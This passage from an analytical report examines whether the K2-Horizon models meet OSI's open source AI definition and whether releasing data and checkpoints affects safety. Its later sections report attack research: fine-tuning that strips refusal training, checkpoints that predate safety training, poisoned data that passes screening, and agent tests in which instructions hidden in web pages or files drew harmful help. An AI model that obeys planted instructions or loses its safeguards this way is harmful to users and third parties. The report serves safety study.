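The weights most clearly meet the definition, because Apache 2.0 is an OSI-approved licence with no restrictions on use. The code covers each stage of training, but the licence statement in *K2-Horizon* applies only to the models and datasets, so a reviewer would need to check the 17 repositories separately. In early September 2026 the flagship would not have met the definition, because IFM had not yet released its data or training code.

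The five published datasets are only part of the pre-training corpus. IFM also drew on public collections, mostly from Nvidia, which it does not redistribute. It prepared about 9.4 trillion tokens from them, though the models were not necessarily trained on all of them. OSI's rule for public data allows developers not to redistribute it if they list the sources. IFM names each collection, the parts it used and their size. It says where to find Nvidia's datasets and one of the code datasets, but for RefineCode, its largest source of code, it only cites a paper.

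The list is less complete for other languages. IFM prepared another 1.9 trillion tokens of multilingual text and doesn't redistribute that either. It says its Hindi corpus comes from several named collections "together with smaller community datasets", which it doesn't name. A complete list of public training data would have to name them, and IFM could do so by extending its table.

Public data may also stop being public. OSI acknowledges that links break and owners withdraw files. If Nvidia took down its collections, outsiders would lose access to a large part of K2-Horizon's corpus, even though IFM had changed nothing.

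#### Data that users must regenerate

For mid-training and post-training, IFM assembled 106 million documents and records of agents at work, about 1.17 trillion tokens. It lists 30 public datasets it converted, with the number of examples it accepted from each, so that part of the data satisfies the rule for public data. But three-quarters of the agent records came from IFM's own pipelines, and IFM offers the pipelines instead of their output.

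This is probably acceptable under version 1.0. OSI wants a skilled person to be able to build a substantially equivalent system, and explicitly does not require exact reproduction. Someone with IFM's code, prompts and choice of generating models could produce similar data. The data would not be identical, partly because IFM sent about five million requests to an outside web-search service while creating tasks, and search results change. The expense doesn't rule it out either, because version 1.0 sets no limit on cost.

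Under OSI's answers, however, this data is part of the preferred form if IFM may legally share it, and a program for making more like it is no substitute. IFM's list of artifacts gives no legal reason for withholding the data, though there may be one for some of it. Many of the coding examples contain real code from GitHub, and IFM might not have the right to republish all of it. Withholding the purely synthetic conversations is harder to justify, since IFM has published trillions of tokens of synthetic text from pre-training.

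IFM's documentation of one internal dataset falls short of the definition on either reading. IFM accepted 52,640 conversations from a collection of coding-agent sessions. It reports the number of sessions and how it converted them, but not who took part or what tasks they worked on. OSI would let IFM withhold such data for privacy, but only if IFM described the data's origin and contents in detail.

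#### Copyright in the published text

IFM licensed TxT360-v2, its web text dataset, under CC BY 4.0. It does not own the millions of web pages in the dataset, so it can license only its own contribution, such as the selection and added annotations. The license does not give users a newspaper's permission to copy its articles from the dataset.

This probably doesn't disqualify K2-Horizon. OSI requires approved terms for *information* about the data, but version 1.0 of its definition sets no licence for the data itself. OSI adds in its 2025 report that large datasets inevitably contain some copyrighted material, and that finding it should not disqualify a model. It also notes that European law in some cases lets developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. IFM may therefore have taken on more legal risk by publishing its web text than by only listing the sources, which OSI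 would also have accepted.

K2-Horizon comes very close to meeting the wording of version 1.0. It could qualify if IFM completed its source lists, described the internal sessions and put suitable licences on all its code. Under the stricter reading in OSI's answers, IFM would also have to publish all the mid- and post-training data it can lawfully share. K2-V2 comes closer to meeting that requirement because IFM released datasets for its later training stages.

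### Should open source AI include all the data?

Critics wanted OSI to settle this question by requiring developers to release all training data. The forum post *Overarching concerns with Draft v.0.0.8 and suggested modifications* states that "an AI system must include the data used to train the system". A participant in the same discussion compared a trained model to a software binary, the machine-readable file produced from source code. A binary isn't considered open source if its source code is unavailable, and without the training data, nobody can rebuild a model or know what went into it. Julia Ferraioli and Amazon's open source team proposed a slightly softer rule that would let developers release synthetic data if they had a good reason to withhold the original data.

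Some of the opposition came from Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had worked on OSI's Llama 2 review, said in November 2024 that he planned to draft a resolution for Debian's members to vote on. In January, Whitton (2025) was still asking him about the resolution in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*.

OSI rejects the comparison between training data and source code. It argues that people write software line by line, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training, and that those who modify a finished model don't necessarily go back to the original data. LLM360's history supports this to some extent, since IFM turned Qwen into K2-Think without seeing Alibaba's pre-training text.

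But modification is only one of the four freedoms, and the critics have the better argument on another, the freedom to study a model. OSI concedes that training data is important for this. With only a description of the training data, EleutherAI could not have changed the pronouns in Pythia's training text, and LLM360 could not have measured what Amber memorised.

OSI's legal argument is more persuasive. A hospital may have permission to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them, and OSI wants open source AI to exist in medicine. It adds that the meaning of "public domain" varies between countries, and that much Indigenous knowledge has protections that don't fit open licences. OSI thinks that requiring developers to release all training data would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche, while proprietary developers trained on whatever the law allowed. Carlo Piana, an OSI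 board member, said in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSIs Open Source AI Definition* (2024) that the wording also left room for understanding of AI to improve.

#### The Pile and the Common Pile

Pythia is a hard case for the critics. EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) describes as "legally challenged in the US". If a model were open source only when anyone could lawfully share all its training data, Pythia's status would depend on the outcome of copyright disputes. Few models have been more useful to outside researchers, so a definition that excluded it would seem perverse. A strict critic could reply that the problem lies with the Pile, and that OSI should not weaken its definition to accommodate a dataset that people may have no right to share.

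EleutherAI has since produced the Common Pile, an alternative made up of openly licensed text. OSI welcomed it in a 2025 report as one of a growing number of truly open datasets. The Common Pile weakens the claim that a full-data rule would leave almost nothing, at least for general language models. It doesn't help a hospital, and it may not help a developer at the scale of K2-Horizon, whose team sorted through 6.75 trillion tokens of web documents. Most web pages carry no open licence, so a developer restricted to openly licensed text would have to give up much of that material or replace it with synthetic text.

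### The complaint that OSI asks too much

Companies that release only weights have the opposite complaint. When the definition came out, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Meta's Llama models fail because of their licence and because Meta doesn't disclose enough about their data. Stability AI fails because it requires businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy a licence, and Mistral restricts commercial use of some of its models. SiliconANGLE expected many more companies to be upset.

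According to a message quoted by Jonathan (2024) on a Debian mailing list, Meta would have to adopt a new licence, list all public training data with its sources, and release the entire training pipeline. Its writer doubted that Meta would ever do this, but thought the result would be good for the world even without the full dataset. Matt White had also objected to the information requirement during the drafting. He argued that many developers withhold data, so it was unreasonable to expect them to reveal everything needed to replicate their data pipelines if the data itself was optional.

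LLM360 is a counterexample, since a fairly small team met most of these demands with Amber in 2023. It doesn't show that Meta could do so as cheaply, because a large company is a more attractive target for copyright suits and a detailed list of sources would help plaintiffs. Others in the drafting debate wanted OSI to recognise degrees of openness and give developers credit for partial disclosure or for a licence that forbids harmful uses. OSI refused, and Maffulli insisted that the definition would remain binary.

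OSI has not revised the definition since. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), published on 10 November, announces a series of meetings about the definition's future, and the site menu on its *ATO 2026* (2026) page still listed version 1.0 on 1 December. If OSI adds the duty to share open data to a later version, IFM will need to publish more of K2-Horizon's later training data or explain why it can't.

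## Does releasing data and checkpoints as well as weights make AI safer or more dangerous?

Most arguments about the safety of open models are about weights, which account for most of the misuse risk. Fully open models also come with public data, code and checkpoints, which add smaller risks and let outsiders run safety experiments that they could not run with weights alone.

### What releasing weights adds

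A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, close abusive accounts and fix a flaw for every user at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, explains why a developer loses these powers by publishing weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but nobody can recall the copies on other people's machines. Users can also ignore updates and fine-tune away a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

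One professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who lack the skill, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because few others can run them. K2-Horizon's flagship has some of this protection, since its weights fill 214 GiB of memory even in the most compressed version, but the smaller K2-Horizon models run on a laptop.

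The usual reply is to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Researchers still cite Seger et al. (2023) on the dangers of modified and unmonitored models, and Kapoor et al. (2024) on the doubt about how much danger open weights add. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure.

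Experts have found it easier to agree on the measure than to apply it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what was available before.

The reply also weakens if every developer compares its model only with the previous release. Suppose each new model raises some risk by a fraction $r$, which its developer considers acceptable. After $n$ releases the risk has grown from $R_0$ to

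$$R_n = R_0(1+r)^n$$

If twenty releases by different developers each raise the existing risk by 5%, together they multiply it by about 2.7. These numbers are illustrative, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound in this way. Measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of the releases, would avoid the problem.

For K2-Horizon, the marginal-risk reply is more convincing about biological weapons than about cyberattacks. The flagship is weak in expert science, so it probably adds little for someone who wants help with a biological weapon. But it is strong at coding and agentic work, and someone planning a cyberattack may not find a much better open-weight model.

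### What data, code and checkpoints add

Releasing training code and data pipelines spreads know-how, and a malicious group could use K2-Horizon's code and pipelines to build a model with no safeguards. But most such groups can't afford pre-training. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a group with that much money could hire people who already know how to build one.

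Post-training is much cheaper than pre-training. IFM post-trained its flagship in about 13 days, according to *K2-Horizon*, and anyone can now apply IFM's reinforcement-learning code to an existing open-weight model. The post-training code therefore probably adds more to misuse risk than the pre-training code. It is also the code that legitimate developers of open models have most lacked.

Intermediate checkpoints include versions from before a model learned to refuse harmful requests. They save an attacker the work of removing safeguards, but Tse and colleagues report that a few harmful examples can undo safety training. Developers who keep their data private often still publish a base model, as Alibaba did with the Qwen model behind K2-Think.

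The risks from publishing data are harder to dismiss. A web corpus can contain private details about people and technical text that would help someone cause harm. Most of the corpus comes from public pages, but a published copy preserves text that its owner may since have deleted.

A released corpus might also give attackers good text for teaching a model dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that finding such text may be the hardest part for them. It notes that a fairly harmless research version of such a dataset, with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

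O'Brien and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from a training corpus, then published the resulting models and the filtering code but withheld the removed text. The web corpus they started from is public, so a determined person could repeat much of the filtering, but would have to sort the text themselves. A fully open developer could adopt the same policy. LLM360's framework calls for details of the filtering and OSAID calls for the code, but neither calls for the release of text that was not used in training.

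### What outsiders have learned from open training records

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, used Amber's 360 checkpoints to study when a model learns concepts that matter for safety. They gave each checkpoint pairs of opposites, such as true and false statements or toxic and harmless ones, and recorded its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell the opposites apart from the activations alone. They trained one probe for each of the 32 layers at every checkpoint, or 11,520 probes for each of five topics: reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness to typing errors.

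The probes became more accurate early in pre-training and then levelled off, and they were most accurate in the middle layers. Amber could therefore represent the difference between true and false statements long before any fine-tuning to make it behave well. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, since a model may represent a statement as false and still repeat it.

Qian and colleagues next tried to make AmberChat, a fine-tuned version of Amber, use this information. They took the average activation for truthful examples, $\bar a_{+}$, subtracted the average for untruthful ones, $\bar a_{-}$, and added the difference to AmberChat's activations as it wrote:

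$$h' = h + \alpha(\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-})$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ the altered one and $\alpha$ the strength of the change. They computed the difference once from a checkpoint halfway through pre-training and once from AmberChat itself.

| Measure (%) | AmberChat unaltered | Altered using halfway checkpoint | Altered using AmberChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers | 37.3 | 68.4 | 66.2 |
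| Toxic output (lower is better) | 9.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 36.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |

The method greatly improved truthfulness and slightly reduced general knowledge. When the team used it to reduce stereotyping instead, the truthfulness score fell to 28.5. Activations from the halfway checkpoint beat AmberChat's own by only about two points, so a researcher with just the final weights could have had nearly all of the improvement. The finding about timing did need LLM360's checkpoints, but it comes from a single model.

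*Deep Ignorance* is stronger evidence that open data can improve safety. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with Pythia's architecture on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the whole corpus and the others on filtered versions. The strict filter dropped every document containing two or more terms connected with dangerous biology, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The milder filter sent some of these documents to a small classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

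The team then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two question formats, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. When the team tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

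Filtering the training data is valuable for open-weight models because users can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. Publishing intermediate checkpoints doesn't weaken this protection, since none of them were trained on the removed text.

The filtered models could still answer questions when given the relevant passage, as a search tool might do, and no defence withstood the combination of supplying the passage and fine-tuning the model. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and their models were small and tested only with multiple-choice questions.

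Closed laboratories can filter their data too, and several say they do, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders can inspect the web text that IFM published for K2-Horizon, and could train small models with and without a suspect portion of it.

Publishing training data lets people inspect it for danger, but they would have to train a model on the data to find some problems. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on false facts. It compares two versions of each set of false statements, only one of which misaligned the model. Two automatic screens for harmful content flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any of these sets and could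 not distinguish the versions, but they caught between 76% and 99% of the examples in sets of openly bad medical and financial advice.

### K2-Horizon's own safety tests

LLM360 released its first model, Amber, with a safety-tuned version called AmberSafe. *K2-Horizon* gives IFM's current view of the risks in its safety chapter, which reports tests of the models first as chatbots and then as agents that can use a browser, files and code.

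In the chat tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 16,458 answers from each model across 88 tasks. On refusing plainly harmful requests, the flagship averaged 0.976 out of 1 and the smallest model 0.873. The flagship was worst at refusing requests for help with cyberattacks. Overall it tied with K2-V2 at 0.901, but it scored lower on resisting attempts to trick it (0.918 against 0.967). It wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than K2-V2, though it still refused about half of the hardest ones.

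The agent tests measured how often a malicious task ended without the model giving usable harmful help. Some tasks stated the harmful goal directly, while others hid harmful instructions in a web page or file that the agent read while doing a harmless job.

| Tasks (%) | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 254 malicious tasks, no usable help | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
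| 194 direct requests, no usable help | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| 40 hidden instructions, no usable help | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 57 harmless tasks, completed | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

K2-Horizon did well when a request sounded harmful but badly when the harm lay in the action it was asked to take. It fully refused only 30% of direct requests for malicious work on files, while GLM-5.2 refused 85%. IFM calls this "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts more to an attack's wording than to the action. The 32-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the flagship, so training a larger model the same way would probably not fix the problem.

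*K2-Horizon* considers the three largest models suitable for chat with external safeguards and further testing. For agent work, it calls for human approval of consequential actions and limits on access to files and code. It does not support unattended use of a model of any size. IFM did not test whether the models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also used a fixed set of attacks, so a person who adapted to the model's answers would probably succeed more often than these attacks did.

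These results provide little evidence about whether openness makes a model safer. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored best on malicious tasks, but it differs from K2-Horizon in almost every part of its training, so the gap can't be attributed to what either developer published. IFM also tested its models with their safety training intact. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test what an open-weight model can do after someone has tampered with it, because a malicious user would run the tampered version. IFM's safety chapter doesn't include such a test or estimate how much risk publishing the models adds.

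The tests are more informative about accidents, such as an agent following instructions hidden in a web page. Outsiders can use K2-Horizon's checkpoints to see at which stage this weakness appears, but they can't easily trace it to particular examples without the finished post-training data.

### Safety under the open source definition and the EU AI Act

OSAID sets no safety conditions, so a developer can meet it without running any safety tests. It guarantees use without permission, which rules out limiting downloads to approved users, one of the precautions Tse and colleagues suggest for riskier models. Developers can still release a model in stages under OSAID, as long as the last stage is open to everyone. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, giving it first to vetted security partners, then offering wider access through its own service, and publishing the weights last.

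The European Union's AI Act links openness to risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply it to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The last exemption matters to LLM360 because its institute is based in Abu Dhabi. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, architecture and usage information, and must not charge for the model. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They don't have to publish the data itself, so LLM360 gains nothing under the exemption by releasing data and checkpoints as well as weights.

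The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, even if the model is fully open. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

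K2-Horizon's pre-training falls well below it. By the $6ND$ estimate used earlier, the flagship took about $2.1\times10^{24}$ operations. The dense 32-billion-parameter model took more:

$$6 \times 32.2\times10^{9} \times 22\times10^{12} \approx 4.3\times10^{24}$$

Mid-training on another 1.9 trillion tokens raises the two totals to about $2.4\times10^{24}$ and $4.6\times10^{24}$.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must also count the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. IFM's pre-training pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. Even if all the synthetic text counted towards the 32-billion-parameter model, the models that wrote it would have needed an average of about 270 billion active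 parameters, more than eleven times what K2-Horizon's flagship uses, to bring the total above $10^{25}$ operations. Reading prompts and discarding failed outputs would use more compute, but probably not enough to pass that threshold.

K2-Horizon therefore probably keeps the exemption unless the Commission designates one of its models. It might, because the flagship rivals leading open-weight models at agentic work with about a quarter of the compute that would trigger the presumption.
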